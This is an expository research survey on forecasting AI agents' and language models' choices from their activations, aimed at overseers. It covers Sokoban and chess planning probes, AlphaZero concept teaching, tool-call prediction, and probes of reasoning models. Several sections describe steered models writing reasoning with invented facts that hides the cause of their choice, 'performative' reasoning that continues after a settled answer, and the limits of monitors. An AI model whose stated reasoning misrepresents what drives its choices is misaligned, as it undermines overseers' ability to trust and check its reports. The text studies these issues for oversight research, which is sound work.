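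To test whether the agent acts on what the probes read, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels. It pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of similar levels where the box could take either route. Random vectors of similar size redirected the agent in 27.8% of levels and boxes in 4.1%. The effect was weaker in the first layer, where the probe vectors redirected boxes in 56.2% of levels and random vectors did so in 31.5%.

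So DRC's activations do contain a plan, and the agent uses it. This makes the earlier failure with the blue square more puzzling. If the activations record whether the agent will step onto each square, a predictor with access to the blue square's location should be able to combine the two facts. Perhaps 50,000 examples weren't enough for it to learn to do this. Or the plans may have been less developed in the earlier agent, which had a tenth as much training. Either way, a failed readout is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

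The researchers found the plan because they guessed correctly what to look for. In Sokoban, only nearby squares affect what happens on a square, so a plan made of local directions was a natural guess. They also report signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open how often agents learn to plan in less tidy environments.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

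Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Like MuZero, it normally combines its network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the search turned off. The network has 109 million weights and picks a move in a single pass, without trying moves out, yet it achieves a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It handles the 64 squares of the board much as a language model handles 64 tokens, so researchers can examine the activations for each square separately.

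In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it, and then giving checkmate with a rook on h4. To test whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move, the researchers trained a probe to predict the square where White's second move would land, using only activations from the starting position. With activations from after the twelfth layer, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A weak player could use this probe to name the follow-up to a sacrifice that they would never have found themselves, so Vinge's Principle doesn't prevent this kind of forecast.

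The probe's 92% accuracy applies only to selected positions. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. Leela would play the best line in these puzzles, so a probe trained on correct solutions appears to predict Leela. In a new position, an overseer wouldn't know whether Leela had found the solution. The probe also receives the first move's landing square from Leela's output, so it predicts only the rest of the line.

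Leela uses this information about the later move. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board on which a different move was best. Doing this in layer 10 for the square of White's second move lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing the activations for any unrelated square had a much smaller effect.

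Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes could also find the squares of the fifth and seventh moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than on a randomly initialised network. The mechanism also varied with the position. One component that carries information from the later move back to the first matters much more when the opponent captures on the square White has just moved to than in other positions. A method that researchers have checked on sacrifices may therefore work poorly elsewhere. Cruz also found signs that Leela evaluates more than one line. Corrupting the squares belonging to one line often made Leela switch to another, so a decoded line may be one that Leela does not play.

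Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the chess network Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer, but a later layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under the same selection criteria. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles were forced checkmates.

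The look-ahead works in forgotten puzzles too. Probes could find the later winning move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles, and interfering with the look-ahead still affected the network's output. But anyone using such a probe to forecast Leela's move would have predicted the winning line, and Leela would have played something else. In 68% of cases it played a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor attacks the king. The late layers bias the network towards safe play. When the researchers steered the network against this bias, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that finding a circuit isn't enough to predict behaviour, since something else in the network may override it. Jenner and colleagues couldn't have seen this problem, because they had kept only puzzles that Leela solved.

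In the same study, the network's ranking of possible moves had almost no correlation with its final ranking through the middle layers. The agreement rose sharply only in the last few layers. The top-ranked move halfway through a single pass is therefore of little use for predicting the final choice, though a probe trained to forecast the final move might do better at an early layer.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero has learned

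In all these experiments the predictor was a trained program. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how well people can anticipate a system stronger than they are. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers extracted ideas from its activations and tested whether four grandmasters could learn them.

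They looked for each idea as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. For a given position, the program's search provides a line of play that it chose and worse lines that it rejected. If $z_t^+$ is the activation vector after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ is the corresponding vector for a rejected line, the researchers sought a vector $v$ with as few large entries as possible that satisfied

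$$v\cdot z_t^+ \;\geq\; v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{for every } t.$$

In other words, the quantity that $v$ measures should be higher throughout the line of play that AlphaZero preferred. Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. The researchers kept a vector only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions illustrating it to choose the same moves as the full version. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder for being too close to patterns in human games, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

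The four players were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores also show how often the players anticipated the program, although they were trying to find the best move.

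| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters matched AlphaZero in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. In one of the initial puzzles, a grandmaster made the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later.

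With only four players, the study shows that some improvement is possible but gives little evidence of how large it is. If teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The players improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves in general, without teaching them any particular idea.

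The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied the same number of AlphaZero's moves chosen without access to its activations, so we can't tell how much the white-box access contributed. The researchers did run this control on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions chosen to illustrate an idea than from randomly chosen ones. The grandmasters saw only examples that other people had used activations to select, and then relied on their own judgement. Even after studying these examples, some of the best players in history failed to find AlphaZero's move more than half the time. Teaching an overseer to think like the model seems much less promising for forecasting its exact choices than reading those choices from the model with a probe.

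### Predicting before the input arrives

Every forecast so far started from a particular board position. A more ambitious goal is to predict from a network's internals how it will respond to inputs unlike any it has processed before. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as requiring the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs.

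In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried this on 270 small networks that judge whether strings of brackets are acceptable. Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree about "())(()", which has three brackets of each kind but closes one before it has opened. The researchers left all strings like this out of the training data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so the researchers could tell almost nothing from those answers about which rule it had learned.

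In many cases, the networks' internals did reveal which rule a network would apply to new strings. The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the string. In some networks, a head processing familiar strings gave consistently more or less attention to positions where too many brackets had closed. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. This is evidence that an overseer with white-box access can sometimes distinguish two systems whose past behaviour is identical, which is necessary for detecting honesty that depends on supervision.

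A head that predicts which rule a network follows doesn't always implement that rule. When the researchers disabled these heads, some kinds turned out to have been counteracting the nesting rule. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair can predict a person's response to painkillers without causing it. They found a similar pattern in 79 small language models that turn statements into questions, where disabling the predictive heads didn't change the models' behaviour on new sentences. A predictor can use such a correlation, but has to establish it first. The researchers could do so because they had hundreds of networks trained on the same task and could check how each one treated the new strings, whereas an overseer usually has only one large model.

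The bracket networks are also tiny, with one to three layers and 64 activations per position, and the researchers knew which two rules to look for. Even so, a few networks judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, accepting any that began with an opening one. They didn't use this shortcut on familiar strings. The shortcut may be left over from early in training, and it appeared only in single-layer networks trained without a penalty on large weights. Someone who had considered only the two intended rules would have misjudged these networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as still a significant challenge for interpretability.

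The Alignment Research Center uses a network's weights alone. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over a distribution of inputs without running it on any of them.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it has two inputs, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies them by weights 3 and 4, adds the results to get $z$, and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then $z$ also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and the average output is

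$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99.$$

The weights give the neuron's average output directly. Estimating it by averaging the outputs on 10,000 random inputs would typically produce an error of about 0.03.

In a network with several layers, the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve, and they are correlated with each other. The method therefore carries an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer. It starts with their averages and correlations, then adds terms called higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Each extra order makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation. The departures are smaller in wider networks, so the method works best in those. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer, the researchers prove that their best version reaches a given small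 error about $n$ times faster than sampling, assuming a fixed number of layers and certain simple kinds of neuron.

The researchers tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. It beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million, and in some cases its error was more than 100 times lower. It did particularly well at estimating the probability of rare outputs, and its advantage grew as the outputs became rarer. An overseer who relies on running copies of the model has the most trouble with these rare outputs.

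This result shows that running a network isn't always the most efficient way to find out what it does on average. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and training creates structure that the approximations may not capture. The inputs also came from a distribution with an exact formula, and nobody has such a formula for the emails that an agent will receive next week. Finally, the method estimates how often something happens over all inputs. That could help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release, but a Newcomb predictor needs to know what the model will choose in a particular case.

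### Why an explicit plan is easier to read

MuZero's plan is a list of moves, which is almost the same as the forecast. The predictor still has to learn how closely the agent will follow the plan, but not how the plan is encoded. DRC's plan is spread over thousands of activations. Before Bush and colleagues could read it, they had to work out which activations belonged to which square, guess that these recorded directions of travel, and label examples from 3,000 completed levels. Reading a plan is even harder in larger networks. Sharkey and colleagues note that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, so there may be no single neuron that represents one step of a plan.

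Anyone can confirm from MuZero's code that it chooses the move its search visited most often. In a network without a separate planner, researchers have to establish the connection between plan and action by experiment, and in Leela that connection failed in thousands of puzzles. MuZero's explicit plan can still change, because it searches again before every move. Even with the plan, the predictor got at least one of the five moves wrong 13% of the time.

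Developers can make an explicit plan easier to read. The original MuZero predicts only what it needs for choosing moves, not what the board will look like. Chung and colleagues trained their agent's world model to predict every feature of the board, including those that don't affect the reward. That is probably why MuZero's plans helped with the blue square. The change did not make the agent play worse. They could add this requirement because the world model was a separate part with a known job. A language model reading a prompt has no such part, so researchers have to look for its plans as Bush and colleagues did, by guessing what the activations might record and training a probe to find it.

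## Experiments that decode a language model's choice before it is stated

### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model will call one of the tools listed in its prompt. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, a tool call is the right response to about 57% of requests. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. BFCL mixes simple requests that a listed tool can satisfy with requests that no listed tool matches.

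The researchers trained a separate probe for each sampled layer at each of nine positions, from the end of the prompt to the first token after the reasoning. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best layer's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to almost 1 by the end. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a similar pattern.

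The dip may reflect a limit of the probe rather than indecision in the models. The last token of the prompt has the same role in every run, but the token 5% of the way through the reasoning could be anything, and its activation has to help produce the next word. A linear probe that reads only this token may miss information that the model can still retrieve from earlier tokens through attention. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at forecasting answers in the middle of long reasoning, while a probe that combined all the tokens so far succeeded. Even when a probe appears to decode the answer midway, the result can mislead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found that a probe may pick up the option a model is about to mention rather than the one it has chosen.

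Esakkiraja and colleagues also turned each probe's output into a yes-or-no forecast. The forecasts from before the reasoning and at the end of it agreed in just over 80% of runs. Since the late forecast almost always matched the model's actual choice, the early forecast must have been wrong in nearly a fifth of runs.

An error rate that high may seem inconsistent with an AUROC above 0.95, but the two figures measure different things. AUROC compares pairs of runs, and most pairs are easy to rank. Agreement requires a verdict on each run separately, including the borderline ones. Suppose that half the runs end in a tool call, and that the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

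$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best possible accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to an accuracy of 88%, and an AUROC of 0.90 to 82%. A badly placed cut-off reduces accuracy further without affecting the AUROC. If a probe scores three tool runs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and three no-tool runs at 0.6, its AUROC is 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5 it forecasts a tool call every time and is right only half the time.

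The 80% agreement rate matters more to someone who has to act on each forecast. It should be compared with a baseline of 51%, the rate at which two unrelated readings would agree if each were "tool" 57% of the time. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the probe misread the model's initial tendency or the model later departed from it, the two kinds of error in the earlier two-stage calculation.

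Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline. This is a serious gap, because many of the choices may be predictable from the prompts alone. In some When2Call prompts, the list of tools is empty. In BFCL, the requests that need a tool come from different collections than the requests that need none, and the wording may differ between them.

### Pushing a model towards the other choice

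The researchers then used steering to test whether this signal influences the choice. They added the vector that separates tool runs from no-tool runs to induce a tool call, or subtracted it to suppress one. For each model, benchmark and direction, they used 100 requests held out of the training data. The table gives the share of choices that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
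|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, changed none of the choices, so the flips weren't simply the result of disturbing the model. But a direction that predicts choices well doesn't always have much influence on them. GLM-Z1-9B kept most of its choices on When2Call, even though probes had predicted them with an AUROC above 0.90.

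In one example, a user writes "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, the reasoning relied on invented facts, default values or user intentions. Someone who read only the reasoning would see an argument for the tool call but no sign that steering had caused it.

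The steering results don't show that the model had made its decision by the end of the prompt. The researchers derived the vector from activations at that point, but they applied it throughout the run, so it could also have acted while the model wrote its reasoning and its choice. Steering induced a tool call in 62% of When2Call cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first and in 29% when it didn't, perhaps partly because a longer output gives the vector more tokens to act on. A stricter test would apply the vector only at the last token of the prompt.

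*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* has the same limitation, which its researchers acknowledge. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Steering often changed correct answers to incorrect ones. One steered model's reasoning included the false statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In other cases the facts in the reasoning were true, but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

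Random vectors of the same length also reversed many answers in this experiment. As the steering grew stronger, the random vectors' success rate approached one half, as we would expect if the model had broken down and was guessing. The probe's direction always worked better than the random vectors, most clearly in the two largest models. In a separate test on a reasoning model, neither kind of vector reversed many answers.

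The same researchers tested more directly whether the answers depended on the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. More answers changed when they inserted flawed reasoning that implied the opposite answer. On questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, more than half changed in every model, although the probe predicted the models' ordinary answers to these questions almost perfectly. So a contrary argument may change a model's answer even when a probe can predict that answer in advance.

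### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues asked how early in its reasoning a model's final answer becomes readable. They used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science problems, which usually take several steps to solve.

The experiment compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from part of its reasoning. The first was a probe that pooled the activations of all the tokens so far, with learned weights that favored the useful ones. The second was forced answering, which cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that read the partial reasoning and reported which answer the text indicated, or "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate one.

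On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the model's final answer a probability above 0.90 from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually.

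Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model keeps deliberating in its text when its activations already reveal a confident answer. They measure this by averaging the difference between the slopes of the monitor's and the probe's accuracy curves over the course of the reasoning. This is roughly how much more accuracy the monitor gains than the probe. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.97 and the monitor's from 0.40 to 0.94. Their gains are 0.12 and 0.54, so the performativity is about 0.42. The measured performativity of DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 and 0.227 respectively.

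A value of 0.417 doesn't mean that 42% of the reasoning is for show. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero, so a value near zero can occur even when the activations reveal more than the text does.

The monitor's accuracy is also a poor measure of how well someone could forecast from text alone, because the researchers let it reply "N/A" so that it would report the model's conclusion instead of working out the answer itself. Someone who knows the right answer to an easy question can usually forecast a strong model's answer without reading the model's text, so the probe is more useful to an overseer who doesn't know the answer. But forced answering also gave accurate forecasts early on, and it requires only a copy of the model.

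A probe's early prediction of a model's final answer can be confident and still wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. It first favoured the answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At the 38th step, the model considered the differences between the two versions, and both its answer and the probe's prediction changed.

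Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested models on 12 tasks, including some that models can barely do without reasoning. One of these, Parity, asks whether a particular digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The prompt fully determines the answer, but a model that answers immediately does little better than chance. The researchers trained a small nonlinear network to predict the final answer from the activations at each token. The network gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 after Qwen3-32B had counted the second-to-last digit, and 0.94 after it had counted the last. The final answer was no easier to predict in advance from the activations of a smaller model that the researchers had trained on these tasks.

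On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the network did better than chance within the first few tokens. But the answers it decoded this early were correct less often than those the model gave when told to skip its reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations contain a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for working it out. They also tried to forecast the length of the reasoning. This worked for Parity, but longer sequences take longer to count, so anyone could have made much the same forecast from the prompt.

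*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found a similar divide when it probed five small models before they began to reason. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for detecting anachronisms and for judging whether social behaviour is acceptable. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. The words that corresponded to the probes' directions were mostly general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than labels for the answers. So the probes seem to detect the model's assessment of the question, which usually leads to a particular answer.

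### Probes that decline to forecast

If early readings work for only some prompts, an overseer needs to know whether a new prompt is one of them. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built linear probes that make a forecast only when their confidence is above a threshold. The probes read Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt. Using a separate set of examples, the researchers chose the lowest threshold above which at least 90% of forecasts were right. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 examples score above 0.7 and the probe forecasts 510 of them correctly (85%), while 400 score above 0.8 and it forecasts 364 of them correctly (91%). If these were the only two thresholds, the researchers would choose 0.8, and the probe would make no forecast for the other 600 examples.

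On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where the model wrote an explanation before answering, the probes were confident enough to make a forecast in 37% of cases on average. They did best at forecasting whether the model would refuse malicious requests, as instructed, making a forecast for over 83% of those prompts and being right more than 90% of the time. When the model had to either answer a question or say it was unanswerable, the probes were as accurate but made forecasts for only 44% of prompts in one dataset and 15% in another. Forecasting whether the model would break a required output format was harder. For one format, the probes made forecasts for little more than 8% of prompts in some datasets and none in another.

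The 90% target is reliable only if new prompts resemble those the researchers used to set the threshold. In their main experiment, Ashok and May used the probe's forecast as the answer whenever the probe was confident, and otherwise let the model reason. This reduced computation by 65% on average, with no average loss of accuracy. When they instead trained the probes and set the thresholds on other datasets, the reduction rose to 81% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. The second experiment covered fewer kinds of task, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they are what we would expect if the probes were overconfident on unfamiliar prompts.

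Xu and colleagues tried a similar approach with Qwen3-32B. If their network was confident about the answer within the first five reasoning tokens, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. With a strict confidence threshold, they stopped the reasoning on 16.2% of the commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points. The network's confidence therefore distinguished easy prompts from hard ones reasonably well, even though most easy prompts didn't pass the threshold.

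The text may also give some warning of a change of mind. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues' probe had at least 90% confidence throughout. These responses had fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others, so visible hesitation is a reason to trust an early forecast less. But the researchers found that hesitation in the text did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's reading, so an overseer can't rely on the text for advance warning.

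Declining to forecast makes sense for a monitoring system that can pass difficult cases to a person, but it does not help a predictor who must act on a forecast in every case.

### Predicting success is not predicting a choice

Some researchers forecast whether a model will answer correctly, which is a different problem from forecasting what it will answer. Knowing that a model has a 90% chance of solving an equation doesn't tell us the solution. An overseer who knows the solution can use a forecast of success to predict the model's answer, but an overseer less capable than the model often won't know it. And many choices, such as whether to accept an offer, may have no correct answer.

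Ashok and May's probes could often predict which option a model would choose, but were close to random at predicting whether it would be wrong. They suggest that a linear probe can use only knowledge the model already has, and that a model able to recognise its mistake might not make it.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did better at forecasting success in mathematics and programming in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. Their probes used activations from the last few tokens of the prompt. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, has low, medium and high reasoning settings, so they could test it on the same problems with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows how well each predictor forecast whether the most common of the model's five answers would be correct. The last column gives results for a text-only baseline that uses weighted word counts.

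| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe (AUROC) | Nonlinear probe (AUROC) | Word counts (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. Because the nonlinear probe's accuracy recovered at the high setting, Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still present but in a form that a linear probe can't detect. However, the recovery could easily be noise. Each AUROC is an average over three sets of problems, one of which has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of those (93.3%) at the high setting, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked two failures.

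A second test, on 2,975 competition problems, gives firmer evidence of a decline. The researchers forecast the share of the model's attempts that would succeed. Between the low and high reasoning settings, the rank correlation between forecast and result fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe, from 0.44 to 0.11 for the nonlinear probe, and from 0.42 to 0.25 for word counts. With more reasoning, success therefore became harder to predict from the prompt by all three methods, not just the two that use activations. Perhaps this is because the model solved most of the problems that look difficult, and its remaining failures followed less of a pattern. On programming problems, the linear probe's AUROC barely changed, at 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69.

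A decline that seems to come from long reasoning can also come from a change in which problems remain. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used a probe to forecast from the first tokens of a model's reasoning whether it would solve a maths problem. The AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens, stayed around 0.8 for about 100 tokens, and later fell because easy problems had dropped out of the sample. By token 512, only 566 of the 1,500 problems were still in progress, and most of those were hard. The probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant among easy problems alone and among hard problems alone.

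David's early result also depends partly on the mix of problems. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 across all problems, but 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. The difference came from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which someone reading the problems might also be able to do. David also capped the output at 512 tokens, so the model may have failed some problems because it ran out of space.

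### Where deliberation does the most work

Parity is an extreme case of a broader pattern, in which early forecasts do worst on tasks that models can't complete without reasoning. Steering experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues add some support within a single kind of choice, as they suggest that models reason longer when their initial tendency is weak. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction of steering, the unsteered model had reasoned longer over the choices that steering reversed than over those that held, although in one combination the difference was trivial. When the researchers induced tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, for example, the choices that flipped had originally taken an average of 420 tokens of reasoning, compared with 158 for those that held.

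How much reasoning improves a model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well a probe can decode its answer early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that probes do worse on tasks where reasoning helps more. But averaged over the paper's five models, reasoning improved accuracy by similar amounts on logical deduction (9.7 points) and sports (9.4 points), while the average AUROC was 0.75 for logical deduction and 0.91 for sports. Within logical deduction, probes even tended to do better on the models that reasoning helped more.

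| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.88 |

Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and its answers were the easiest to forecast, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest. One possible explanation is that the smaller model's answers depended more on chance. It was right on only 62% of two-option questions, so it may often have been close to guessing, and the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness, which no probe can forecast.

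A probe may fail to read an answer in advance for at least two reasons. The model may not have worked the answer out yet, or it may be about to guess. An overseer could distinguish these by running the model several times on the same prompt. If the answers vary, the best available forecast is a probability. If the answer is always the same but the probe can't read it beforehand, the model probably works it out during its reasoning, and running a copy of the model will predict it better than the probe.

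Larger models can be easier to read on the same questions. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, with smaller models trained to imitate it. On MMLU, the probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, was near chance at the start of the reasoning, and its accuracy rose sharply only in the second half. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was highly accurate almost immediately. Ashok and May also found that their probes worked better on larger versions of Llama 3. The reason may be that more capable models can settle more of a question before they start to write. But developers will also give these models harder work, and decisions they reach only after long reasoning will remain difficult to read from the prompt.

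## Control experiments on what the readout shows

### A decision or the next words

When a model compares options in writing, its activations must contain the information needed to produce each option's name just before it writes that name. A probe trained to predict the final answer can pick up this signal, because the option a model is about to mention is often the one it ends up choosing. Suppose an agent's reasoning mentions deleting a backup only to rule it out. A probe that had learned to detect upcoming words would raise a false alarm just before the agent wrote "delete".

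Han and colleagues separated the two signals by training the same kind of probe to predict either the model's final answer or the option it would mention next. They recorded activations at the token before the model first named a wrong option. They used only runs in which the model had not yet named the right option and went on to answer correctly, so the two targets always differed. A probe should predict the final answer well if the activations at that point already contain the decision, but only the probe for the next mention should do well if they mainly contain the coming words.

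Their main task was DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so its position and wording give nothing away. The models reasoned in writing and then gave an answer. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability $1/K$. The next option mentioned is always a wrong one, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would score $1/(K-1)$. Han and colleagues subtract the appropriate chance level from each probe's accuracy and call the difference between the results the emission gap:

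$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right)\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the next mention, $F$ is the final answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B the gap is $(0.966-0.234)-(0.221-0.186)$, or about 0.70. The table gives the share of correct predictions for this case and two other combinations of model and task.

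| Model and task | Next mention | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 | 0.211 | 0.166 | 0.173 |

In the first row, the probe found the final answer in about 78 of 353 puzzles, compared with about 66 expected from guessing. The researchers didn't count a difference this small as a signal. The evidence from logical deduction is weaker because some of the readings there come after the model gave the answer.

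The researchers also aligned Qwen3.5-4B's runs at the point where the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe for the final answer was right 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A settled decision should remain readable after the model has stated it, so the fall suggests the probe was mostly detecting the answer word itself.

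A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it. To check this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to the activations and trained the probe again. It then found the answer in 97.5% of puzzles. With a tenth of the vector, it found the answer in 31.7%, and with about a thirtieth, in 24.9%, compared with 22.1% for the unaltered activations. If the unaltered activations contained the final answer in this form, the signal was extremely faint. They could still have contained it in another form that the probe couldn't detect.

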